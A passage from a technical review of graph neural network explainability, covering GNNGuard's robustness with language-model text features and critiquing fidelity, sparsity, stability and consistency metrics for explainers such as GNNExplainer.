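We can also infer little from the results about the benchmark's five evasion defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues studied attacks on edges, and only one of their seven defences also tries to protect features. They left out adversarial training, partly because each adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to work through many simulated attacks during training. So the benchmark's graph defences have failed adaptive tests, while its image defences mostly haven't been tested this way on graphs.

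### GNNGuard with better text features

How well a similarity filter works also depends on how the features represent each node. Most older tests used a bag of words, which records the words in a text but ignores their meaning and order. Lei and colleagues re-evaluated GNNGuard and other defences on ten datasets whose nodes come with full texts, which they converted into vectors with modern language models such as RoBERTa. In the evasion tests, they used attacks that changed 20% of the edges and were built against an ordinary GCN with bag-of-words features.

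GNNGuard ranked near the top against these edge attacks when it used RoBERTa, but low when it used a bag of words. Lei and colleagues attribute the improvement to its filter. RoBERTa's vectors separate links within a class from links between classes more clearly, so a single similarity threshold can remove many of the harmful edges and keep more of the useful ones.

They also found that the best threshold for training differs from the best one for prediction. The model needs enough edges to learn from during training, but it can work with fewer at prediction time. Their modified version, Guardual, therefore uses a stricter threshold for prediction than for training, and it did better against edge attacks at prediction time than any other robust GNN they tested. Because the model predicts on a sparser graph than it learned from, an explanation would also have fewer edges to choose from.

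Lei and colleagues' main rankings come from transfer attacks, built for one model and tried on another, so the rankings do not overturn the earlier findings about adaptive attacks. In another experiment, they showed how much transferring an attack can matter by adding fake nodes with misleading text to Cora, again using an attack built for a bag of words.

| Model on Cora | Bag of words | RoBERTa |
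|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 59.3% | 85.4% |
| GNNGuard | 67.6% | 83.2% |

GNNGuard raised accuracy by about 8 points with bag-of-words features, while switching the undefended GCN to RoBERTa features raised it by 26. Much of the 26-point gain may exist only because the attacker prepared for different features.

GNNGuard is also weak when the attacker changes the text of existing nodes. In one test, Lei and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts of 40% of the test nodes so that they seemed to belong to other classes. GNNGuard's performance dropped sharply, while an ordinary GCN and GAT held up relatively well. GNNGuard uses a node's text to filter its neighbours, so if that text is false, it may discard the neighbours with accurate text that could have corrected the mistake and keep those that match the false text.

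## Fidelity and sparsity: whether a small part of the graph carries the prediction

We need a way to score a model's explanations before we can say that a defence improved them. Fidelity and sparsity are two of the most common scores for GNNs. Fidelity measures how much the prediction depends on the part of the graph that the explainer selected, and sparsity measures how large that part is. Both are easy to compute, but a model can score well on them for reasons unrelated to the quality of its explanations.

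### Two forms of fidelity

Let $S$ be the explanation, $c$ the class that the model predicts for the whole graph $G$, and $f_c(G)$ the probability it gives to that class. One form of fidelity deletes the explanation and the other keeps nothing else:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f_c(G_i) - f_c(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f_c(G_i) - f_c(S_i)\big)$$

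A good explanation should have a high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, because removing it lowers the model's confidence, and a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ near zero, because the explanation alone is enough to support the prediction. The drops of 0.55 and 0.19 that Yuan and colleagues measured for SubgraphX and GNNExplainer are values of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$. Some researchers subtract $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ from $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ to get a single number, $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$.

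Each form also has a label version, which replaces the change in probability with 1 if the predicted class changed and 0 otherwise. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, use the true class instead of the predicted one, so their label version records whether the model is still right. If a model classifies a physics paper as biology, then as chemistry once the graph is cut down, that version counts no change because both answers are wrong.

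The fraudster from the earlier example has a risk score of 0.9, two old neighbours with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and three new friends with scores of 0.1 each. If the model's probability of fraud is the average of these scores, it is 0.45 on the whole graph, so the model calls the account honest with a probability of 0.55. The table gives the scores of five possible explanations of that prediction.

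| Edges in the explanation | Share of edges | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Class changes when they go? | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | Class changes when only they stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new friends | 0.6 | 0.35 | Yes | −0.15 | No |
| Two of the new friends | 0.4 | 0.18 | Yes | −0.08 | No |
| Two old neighbours | 0.4 | −0.15 | No | 0.35 | Yes |
| All five | 1.0 | 0.45 | Yes | 0 | No |
| None | 0 | 0 | No | 0.45 | Yes |

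Without the new friends, the average risk rises to 0.8 and the probability of "honest" falls to 0.2, which gives a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0.35. With only the new friends, the probability rises to 0.7, which gives a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of −0.15. It is negative because the model is more confident on the explanation than on the whole graph. Whether that counts as good depends on the formula, since one that uses the absolute difference would treat it as an error of 0.15.

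The label versions are coarser. They give the same highest score to all three new friends and to any two of them, although the probabilities move about half as far with only two.

### Why fidelity needs a size

The whole graph also gets the best possible scores on the label versions of fidelity. It always does on $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, because keeping the whole graph leaves the prediction unchanged. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity ignores the size of the explanation and that their own improved version does too. A fidelity score therefore means little until we know how much of the graph the explainer kept. The fairest comparison is between explanations of the same size, such as the second and third rows of the table, where the two new friends score clearly better than the two old neighbours.

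Sparsity supplies the size, but researchers use the word in two opposite ways. Lukyanov and colleagues define it as the share of mask entries that are not zero:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{M_j \neq 0\}$$

The three new friends would score 0.6, where lower is sparser. Many other papers report one minus this share, which gives 0.4, where higher is sparser. The benchmark paper's text describes sparsity as the percentage of features left out, but its formula counts those left in. Its tables follow the formula and mark lower as better.

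This count suits a mask of zeros and ones, but GNNExplainer's masks contain fractions, and an entry of 0.01 counts as much as an entry of 1.

### The benchmark's fidelity scores do not match its formula

The benchmark defines fidelity as an average absolute difference between the model's output on the masked graph and on the original:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|f(G_i^{\mathrm{int}}) - f(G_i)\big|$$

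This is $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ without the sign, so the best value is 0. But the tables mark higher as better, and for two-layer models each dataset's average lies between 0.87 and 0.98. If the program had computed the printed formula on probabilities, these scores would mean that the explanations nearly always failed to preserve the prediction, and the ranking of models would be reversed.

The program more likely computed some kind of agreement, for which 1 is best. This could be, for example, the share of nodes that kept their predicted class, or one minus the difference in probability. For the three new friends, the class stays the same, so the first measure would be 1 and the second would be 0.85. The paper does not specify which measure was used, so a gap of 0.1 between two models could mean that one more node in ten changed class or that the probabilities moved by an extra 0.1.

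### When a mask entry is exactly zero

The benchmark's sparsity score depends on which mask entries are exactly zero. GNNExplainer's sigmoid never produces an exact zero. However, the version Lukyanov and colleagues used, from the popular GNN library PyTorch Geometric, has a separate rule for setting entries to zero.

According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, the program checks the gradient of the prediction loss for each mask entry at the first training step, before adding any penalties, and records the entry as involved in the prediction if the gradient is not zero. After training, a function in the library's base class sets all other entries to zero, according to Debian's packaged copy of *base.py*.

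An edge gets a zero if it is too far from the node for the model's layers to reach. If each node has its own feature mask, a feature also gets a zero when its value is zero, as for a word missing from a paper, because the program multiplies features by the mask and zero times anything is zero. An extremely confident model can also produce zeros, even for edges that matter, because when its score for the predicted class exceeds the others by about 100, the gradient is too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers and rounds to zero.

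The penalty on mask size does not affect this rule and only makes some entries smaller. By default, the program takes 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so each trainable number starts near zero and moves by at most about 1. After the sigmoid, most entries that are not set to zero will lie between about 0.25 and 0.75. Counting the non-zero entries in such a mask therefore shows how much of the input could affect the prediction when the search began, but gives almost no information about which parts the explainer gave higher values.

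The benchmark may not have counted these raw masks. A third layer lets a model reach more of the graph, so it should raise the share of non-zero entries. On the Amazon datasets, however, adding a third layer to the GCN reduced the benchmark's sparsity score from 0.39 to 0.26. The program may have removed small entries before counting, although the printed formula has no such threshold, or the deeper models may have had more gradients that were exactly zero. In either case, the lower score may not mean that the explainer found a more compact explanation.

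### A model that always gives the same answer

Suppose a model gives every account a 0.7 probability of being honest, whatever the graph looks like. An empty explanation reproduces this prediction exactly. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0 whether computed from probabilities or labels, label agreement is 1, and sparsity is 0, the best possible value. PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer would return this explanation, because every gradient is zero and it would therefore set the whole mask to zero.

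The empty explanation is correct, since nothing in the graph affected the answer. However, these scores do not show that the model is better for its users than one with longer explanations. One warning sign is that $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0 for every explanation of the constant model. This sign would not appear in the benchmark, which reports only the form of fidelity that keeps the explanation.

Accuracy gives a second check. Zheng and colleagues separate explaining a classifier from explaining its task, and they mention the constant classifier as one that is explainable even when the task is not. They then show when the first implies the second. Suppose that a classifier is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ and that, given the explanation, the rest of the graph contains at most $\zeta$ of information about the classifier's prediction. The rest of the graph then contains at most

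$$\kappa' \leq \zeta + h_b(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)$$

of information about the true label, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $h_b(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log\epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log(1-\epsilon)$. The proof assumes that if one graph's explanation also appears inside another graph, it is the explanation there too.

With two classes the last term is zero. An error rate of 2% adds about 0.14 bits, so a good explanation of the classifier is also a fairly good explanation of the task. The constant model has $\zeta = 0$, but if the classes are equally common it is wrong half the time and $h_b(\epsilon)$ is 1 bit. A two-class label contains at most 1 bit, so the bound holds even if the explanation contains no information about the label.

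A useful model can cause the same problem on particular nodes. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan model that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than 3 connections. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly 3 connections, so the model rejects her, and deleting any or all of her connections wouldn't change that. An empty set of edges therefore has perfect label fidelity when only the explanation is kept, and every set of edges has a $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of zero.

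Alice was rejected because she lacks a connection, and a mask can only score connections that exist. Zhang and colleagues distinguish factual explanations, which identify a part of the graph that supports the prediction, from counterfactual ones, which identify a small change that would reverse it. Their method considers adding edges as well as deleting them, so it could find that one more connection would have got Alice her loan.

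### Cut-down graphs are unlike the training data

Fidelity also assumes that the model gives sensible answers on the graphs left after the cut. In MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, chemists regard the NO₂ group as an important cause. That group has two edges, while the molecules the model was trained on are far larger. If the model gives a strange answer for a lone NO₂ group, the explanation may be wrong, or the training data may have contained nothing like it, a problem known as distribution shift.

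Zheng and colleagues construct a case where the shift alone gives a correct explanation a bad score. In a version with numbers filled in, each graph has 100 nodes, and each pair of nodes is connected with probability one half, which gives about 2,475 edges. A share $q$ of the graphs also contain a ring that passes through all the nodes in a fixed order. The label is 1 if the graph has the ring and at least 1,250 edges, and the classifier applies this rule without error.

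Nearly every graph has enough edges, so the ring decides the label. Deleting the ring changes the prediction from 1 to 0, and the average $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ over all graphs is $q$, as it should be. But the ring alone has only 100 edges, so the classifier also labels it 0. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is then also $q$, the worst possible value, and $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ is zero.

A random half of the edges does no worse. Neither that half nor the remainder is likely to contain the whole ring, so both forms again equal $q$ and the difference is zero. (Zheng and colleagues give the random selection a score of $2q-1$, which would put it above the correct explanation when $q$ is more than one half, but their definitions seem to lead to a tie.)

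The objection is more serious when we compare models than when we compare explainers. Two explainers tested on one model are subject to the same strange behaviour on small graphs, but a defended model and an undefended one may behave differently on those graphs. If a defence makes a model steadier on damaged inputs, fidelity can rise even though the explainer selected the same edges.

### Robust fidelity

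Zheng and colleagues reduce the shift by making smaller cuts. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that keeps each edge with probability $\alpha$ and drops it otherwise. With $y$ for the true class, their measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)\big]$$

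The first measure deletes a random sample of the explanation's edges from the graph. The second keeps the whole explanation and adds back a random sample of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary measures. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph unchanged, which avoids any shift but gives every explanation a score of zero. The experiments use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so the first measure removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges and the second leaves out about a tenth of the others. They average the results over 50 random samples.

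In the fraud example, $\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}$ for the three new friends is about 0.02 instead of 0.35, because most samples delete none of them. For the two old neighbours it is about −0.01 instead of −0.15. The robust scores rank the two groups in the same order but are much closer to zero, so one can't compare them with ordinary scores.

Zheng and colleagues tested the measures on explanations of known quality. They made these by taking the correct pattern in each graph, deleting up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. They then compared each measure with the edit distance, the number of edge changes that separate an explanation from the correct one. The table shows some of the rank correlations, which would ideally be −1 for the forms that delete the explanation and 1 for the forms that keep it.

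| Model and dataset | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The ordinary measures were nearly useless for the GCN on Tree-Cycles and MUTAG but worked well in other cases, so the damage from distribution shift depends on the model and the data. The robust measures ranked explanations almost perfectly in every row but the last.

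Zheng and colleagues also took one graph from MUTAG and one from BA-2motifs, and compared each graph's correct explanation with a wrong one chosen to get misleading scores on the ordinary measures. BA-2motifs is a set of 1,000 artificial graphs, each a 20-node random graph with either a house-shaped pattern or a five-node ring attached, and the label is the type of pattern. Both wrong explanations had an edit distance of 10.

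| Dataset and explanation | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs, correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.024 | 0.169 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| BA-2motifs, wrong | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.103 | −0.095 |
| MUTAG, correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 | 0.092 | 0.303 | −0.211 |
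| MUTAG, wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 | 0.056 | 0.352 | −0.296 |

On MUTAG, the correct explanation fails as the objection predicts. Deleting it lowers the probability of the true class by 0.619, but keeping only the explanation lowers it by 0.627, so $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ scores the wrong explanation much higher. The robust version scores the correct one slightly higher, though both scores are negative.

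The BA-2motifs graph is stranger, because the ordinary measures barely change for either explanation. The model predicts almost the same thing with the pattern deleted, with only the pattern, and with only some unrelated edges. It may predict this class by default whenever it doesn't detect the other pattern. It would then behave like the constant model on most cut-down graphs, and only a slightly damaged pattern would disrupt its prediction.

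Robust fidelity depends on the choice of $\alpha$. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for the edge-deleting form became positive, the wrong sign, once $\alpha_1$ rose above 0.2. Zheng and colleagues could see this because they knew the correct explanations, but someone without those explanations would find it hard to tell whether 0.1 was small enough. Robust fidelity is also slower to compute, taking 302 seconds instead of 57 for the GCN on MUTAG.

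### Explaining a more robust copy of the model

Distribution shift can also disrupt the search for an explanation, before the explanation is scored. GNNExplainer tries graphs with fractional edge weights, but most GNNs are trained only on graphs whose edges are either present or absent. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested a GCN on BA-2motifs with different weights on the pattern and on the rest of the graph. The GCN was accurate only when both weights were close to 1. It misclassified one graph with weights of 0.9 on the pattern and 0.3 elsewhere, which are similar to the weights a correct explanation would assign. Following the model's gradients at such weights may lead an explainer away from the correct edges.

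Their method, STORE, trains a second model that can handle weighted graphs and explains that one instead. It first runs an ordinary explainer on the original model to select a fairly large set of important edges. It then makes weighted copies of the training graphs, with higher random weights on the selected edges and lower ones on the rest. Before STORE cuts off values outside 0 to 1, an unselected edge outweighs a selected one only once in a thousand draws. The second model trains on both the original and the weighted graphs, and the explainer then runs on it to find a smaller set of edges. Three rounds or fewer of this process are usually enough.

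Chen and colleagues report better explanations on five datasets with several GNNs and explainers. But these are explanations of a surrogate model, and the goal is to explain the original. Chen and colleagues argue that the two models almost surely have the same explanation if the task has two classes, each input has a single correct explanation that stays the same when the graph grows, and both models are close to the best possible accuracy.

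This argument depends mainly on assuming that there is a single correct explanation. That assumption excludes cases where two accurate models reach the same answer from different evidence, which is often what people want an explainer to reveal. Training the surrogate doesn't prevent such cases, because the loss rewards correct labels and has no term for agreeing with the original model. Chen and colleagues do report experiments where the surrogate preserved the original's predictions and explanatory structures, and for any particular dataset this is better support than the theorem.

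STORE creates its surrogate by retraining the model on altered graphs, much as some defences do, so the surrogate of an undefended model might resemble a defended model. Comparing the surrogates of defended and undefended models would then no longer measure the effect of the defence.

### Comparing with a known answer

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways in which comparing explanations with planted patterns can also mislead, even though the researcher already knows which edges determine the label. Zheng and colleagues used planted patterns as their gold standard, and Ying and colleagues used them to test GNNExplainer.

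A graph may contain more evidence than the prediction requires. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and one is enough for the prediction, an explainer that marks one group gives a complete reason, but scoring it against both groups counts half the answer as missing. $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ also fails here, because the second group preserves the prediction when the first is removed.

A weak model may not have learned the pattern. The GCN that Zheng and colleagues explained on MUTAG classified 81% of the test molecules correctly. For the molecules it got wrong, the chemically correct group may have had little to do with the prediction, and an explainer that correctly left the group out would get a low score.

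The correct answer can also be too easy to guess. If the planted pattern is always the edges closest to the node, a program that selects the nearest edges will score well without running the model. A high score would then be no evidence that an explainer had learned anything about how the model works.

This doubt remains even when the model is accurate. The GIN on Tree-Grid, where grid patterns hang from a tree, was right about 97% of the test nodes, yet every fidelity measure ranked its explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the order expected if the planted grid is the correct explanation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly there because it was designed for graph classification, but that is hard to reconcile with 97% accuracy. The model may instead have relied on something other than the planted grid, in which case the fidelity scores could be right. The same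 could happen in the tests of GNNExplainer.

Results on planted patterns may not carry over to real data either. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating GNN explainers, reviews earlier papers that tested explainers on both. In most of them, explainers ranked differently on the standard synthetic graphs than on real graphs. The exception was a survey that introduced three new synthetic benchmarks.

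## Stability and consistency: whether the explanation stays the same

An explanation may reproduce a prediction well and still change when someone runs the explainer again or alters a minor detail of the graph. A rejected loan applicant who acts on it may then be acting on an accident of one run. Stability and consistency measure how much an explanation changes. Lukyanov and colleagues define them as

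$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert M(G_i) - M(G_i^{\mathrm{noise}})\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{Consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(M(G)_i,\, M(G)_{i+1}\big)$$

Stability is the Euclidean distance between the mask for a graph and the mask for a copy with small random changes, so lower is better. Consistency is the cosine similarity between the masks from successive runs on the same input, so higher is better.

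In the benchmark, the noise altered at most 5% of the features and removed at most 5% of the nodes. Lukyanov and colleagues averaged both measures over five runs for each node. They switched off GNNExplainer's edge mask, so its scores reflect only how much the feature masks change.

### Four things that can vary

A mask depends on the input, the trained model and the explainer, so a change in the mask means something different depending on which of them changed.

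| What changes | What stays fixed | What a different mask may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The input, at random | Model and explainer | The explainer is too sensitive, or the model now uses other evidence |
| The explainer's random seed | Input and model | The search for a mask ended somewhere else |
| The model's training seed | Training data and explainer | The two models learned to rely on different evidence |
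| The input, as an adversary chooses | Model and explainer | A damaging change exists, even if random noise would rarely produce it |

Lukyanov and colleagues describe consistency as covering different runs "of the model or interpretation methods", which mixes the explainer's seed with the model's. If the model has not changed, any difference between explanations must come from the explainer. *GRAFT* (2026), which selects the features that matter to a model as a whole, measures how much its selection changes when the model is retrained from a different seed. The Jaccard similarity between the selected features was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but 0.11 for a GAT on Citeseer. The low score might mean that the method is unreliable, but the retrained GATs may also have learned to use different features.

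Random changes and changes chosen by an adversary can also give very different results, since an average over random changes may hide a rare bad one. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a model's internal vectors. Most earlier theory bounds how far these vectors can move in the worst case, whereas this analysis calculates how far they move on average over many inputs.

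Even when a stability test uses random changes, the score depends on how those changes are generated. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) scores the stability of SubgraphX by collecting candidate graphs through random walks on the original graph, keeping the most similar ones, and running SubgraphX again on each. It does this with two measures of similarity, which select different comparison graphs, so identical explanations of the original graph receive different stability scores.

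*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses "stability" differently, to mean how little an explainer's fidelity varies as the explanation gets larger or smaller. An explainer could do well on that measure and still choose different edges every time.

### Distance depends on scale and on the number of entries

Suppose an explainer gives three features the mask (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), and after a little noise it gives them (0.7, 0.8, 0.2). The entries moved by 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is

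$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.224$$

Dividing every entry in both masks by ten reduces the distance to 0.0224, which makes the explanation look ten times more stable. But each mask ranks the features as before, and the noise still moves the second feature ahead of the first. A defence that made the explainer produce smaller numbers would therefore improve the stability score even if the explanations were just as changeable.

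The distance also grows with the number of entries that move. If $k$ entries each move by $d$, the distance is $d\sqrt{k}$, so with $d = 0.1$ it is 1 for 100 entries and 2 for 400. A mask with fewer non-zero entries has fewer that can move, so sparsity and stability will often improve together, and an explainer that always returned an all-zero mask would be perfectly stable.

This effect could account for much of the difference between the benchmark's datasets. The average stability for two-layer models was 0.436 on Cora and 0.931 on Amazon Photo, about 2.1 times as high. But 7.4% of the mask entries were non-zero on Cora and 40.2% on Photo. Allowing for the size of each dataset, Photo's masks would have about 3 times as many non-zero entries if there is one entry per feature, and about 8 times as many if there is one for every feature of every node. The square roots of these ratios are 1.7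 and 2.8, and 2.1 lies between them, so the entries on Photo may have changed no more than those on Cora.

Dividing the distance by the length of the original mask would remove the effect of scale. Comparing the top ten features before and after the noise would show whether a reader would notice a change in the explanation.

### Cosine similarity can hide a change in ranking

Cosine similarity avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying a mask by a constant does not change its direction. But it can stay high when the ranking changes. The masks (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) disagree about which feature matters more, yet their cosine is

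$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{0.90}{1.06} \approx 0.85$$

Mask entries are never negative, so all masks point in broadly the same direction. Two long masks filled with unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Under the default settings, most of GNNExplainer's non-zero entries should fall between 0.25 and 0.75, and random numbers in that range give a cosine similarity of about 0.92.

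GNNExplainer's starting values are even closer together. In PyTorch Geometric, each entry in a feature mask starts at roughly 0.5, with random variation of about 0.025. If the explainer then learned nothing, two masks would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9975, even though their rankings were unrelated. The benchmark's average consistency for GNNExplainer is between 0.997 and 1.000 on every dataset. These scores are too close to this baseline to show whether the runs agreed on the important features, though they don't prove that the rankings were random.

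SubgraphX scored lower on Cora, at 0.937. If its masks contain only zeros and ones and are the same size, the cosine is the share of selected items that two runs have in common. Successive runs would then have agreed on about 94% of the explanation, which may be better evidence of agreement than GNNExplainer's 0.998.

The random start can affect the stability score too. A mask with 100 entries of about 0.5 has a length of 5, and two masks of that length with a cosine of 0.998 are about 0.32 apart. If GNNExplainer starts from new random values after the noise is added, it could produce a distance of this size, a large part of the 0.436 on Cora, even if the noise had no effect. To isolate the effect of noise, one would need to fix the seed or subtract the distance between two runs on the unchanged graph.

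### Bounds on how far an explanation can move

*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) gave the first theoretical analysis of how reliable GNN explainers are. It defines an explanation as stable if it hardly changes under very small perturbations that leave the prediction the same. The benchmark's formula doesn't require the prediction to stay the same.

They prove a bound for each of three explainers. The simplest, VanillaGrad, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a node's features as its explanation. If noise changes the node's features from $x_u$ to $x_{u'}$, then

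$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert_p \leq \gamma\, \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert_p$$

$$\gamma = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_p\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{fc}} \rVert_p \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L} \lVert W_a^{l} \rVert_p\Big) \lVert W_a^{1} \rVert_p$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\hat{y}$ contains the predicted probabilities, $W_{\mathrm{fc}}$ holds the weights of the final classifier, and $W_a^l$ holds the weights that layer $l$ applies to the node's own vector.

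For a model with one message-passing layer, Agarwal and colleagues write the gradient as a product of the prediction error, the weights and the slope of the activation function. The prediction and the weights stay the same, so only the slope can differ between the two inputs. The slope changes by no more than its input, which changes by at most the size of the noise times the first layer's weights. They ignore changes to the neighbourhood because they assume that rewiring is very rare, so the bound covers noise in the features but not in the edges.

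The bound is smaller for models with small weights, which suggests one way a defence could stabilise explanations. It also shrinks when the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. With two classes, raising the probability of the right one from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the error, and therefore the bound, ten times smaller. But the error also multiplies the gradient, so the whole explanation becomes ten times smaller too. A more confident model could therefore have a better stability score simply because its gradients are smaller, as in the example of dividing the masks by ten.

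The other two bounds concern GraphMASK and GraphLIME. GraphMASK trains a small network to identify which edges the GNN can do without at each layer, and its scores can't change much unless the vectors of the nodes at either end of an edge change. GraphLIME fits a simpler model to the predictions in a node's neighbourhood, and its bound depends on the noise and on how the features and predictions vary there. None of these results covers the stability of GNNExplainer.

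### Tests with random noise

Agarwal and colleagues also compared seven explainers and two random baselines on nine datasets, using GraphSAGE for node classification. Each explainer selected its top 25% of features or edges. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to about a tenth of a node's features, rewired a few edges, and ran the explainer again. These changes are much larger than the very small perturbations in the theory, particularly for binary features.

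They measured instability as a normalised distance between the two explanations, and unfaithfulness as the average gap between the model's predictions on the full graph and on the masked graph, for the node and its noisy copies. Lower values are better for both. The table gives results for a graph of 30,000 credit-card customers and for Ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers.

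| Explainer | Instability, credit | Unfaithfulness, credit | Instability, Ogbn-arxiv | Unfaithfulness, Ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| GraphLIME | 0.225 | 0.038 | 0.374 | 0.260 |
| GraphMASK | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

GNNExplainer was as unstable as a random choice of edges. A score of 0.375 can be read as the level of chance because, if two explanations each select a random quarter of the entries, the probability that an entry is in one but not the other is $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. On Cora, GNNExplainer again scored 0.377, while random edges scored 0.196.

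This result is compatible with the benchmark's near-perfect consistency for the same explainer. If most mask values are close to 0.5, tiny differences determine which entries reach the top quarter, so the cosine similarity will be close to 1 even if the selection is mostly random. The two studies used different models and inputs, so this may not fully explain the difference between their results.

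In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) later tested stability on graph classification, mainly by changing edges. They added random edges to each graph and measured the Jaccard similarity between the explanations before and after, with higher values meaning greater stability. Similarity fell as they added more edges. It was generally higher for methods that train one explainer on many graphs, such as RCExplainer and PGExplainer, than for GNNExplainer, which trains separately on each graph. GNNExplainer was also the least stable when they perturbed the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes.

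### The explainer's seed

Part of GNNExplainer's instability under noise comes from its random seed. Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer with three different seeds on the same GCN and the same graphs, taking the top ten edges each time. The table gives the range of similarity across the three pairs of seeds. The last column roughly estimates the similarity between two random choices of ten edges in a graph of average size.

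| Dataset | Average edges per graph | GNNExplainer | RCExplainer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.45 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.34 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.19 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.18 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.07 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.05 |

GNNExplainer did better than chance in this test, but two runs on the film-collaboration graphs of IMDB-B shared only about three of their ten edges. Its scores fall steadily as the graphs get larger, so the 0.80 on AIDS is high largely because ten edges are most of a typical graph there. RCExplainer's scores depend much less on size, so an explainer can be far more repeatable than GNNExplainer on the same model.

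Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of the GCN with explanations of a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE model. They conclude that similarity across architectures is the hardest kind to achieve. This is clear for RCExplainer, whose similarity on Proteins fell from at least 0.85 between seeds to at most 0.42 between architectures. GNNExplainer's scores, though, were 0.28 in both tests on Proteins and fell only from about 0.47 to 0.43 on Mutagenicity. Changing the seed had already altered its explanations so much that changing the architecture made little further difference. When researchers use GNNExplainer to compare a defended model with an undefended one, a real change in what the model relies on could therefore be hard to distinguish from the differences between runs.

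Although GNNExplainer's explanations changed with the seed, they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Kosan and colleagues infer that several explanations of similar quality exist. An inequality in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) helps to show how this can happen. For two masks $M$ and $\tilde{M}$ that are close enough for a linear approximation to hold,

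$$\big|f(G \odot \tilde{M}) - f(G \odot M)\big| \leq \max_{e}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_e}\right| \cdot \lVert \tilde{M} - M \rVert_1$$

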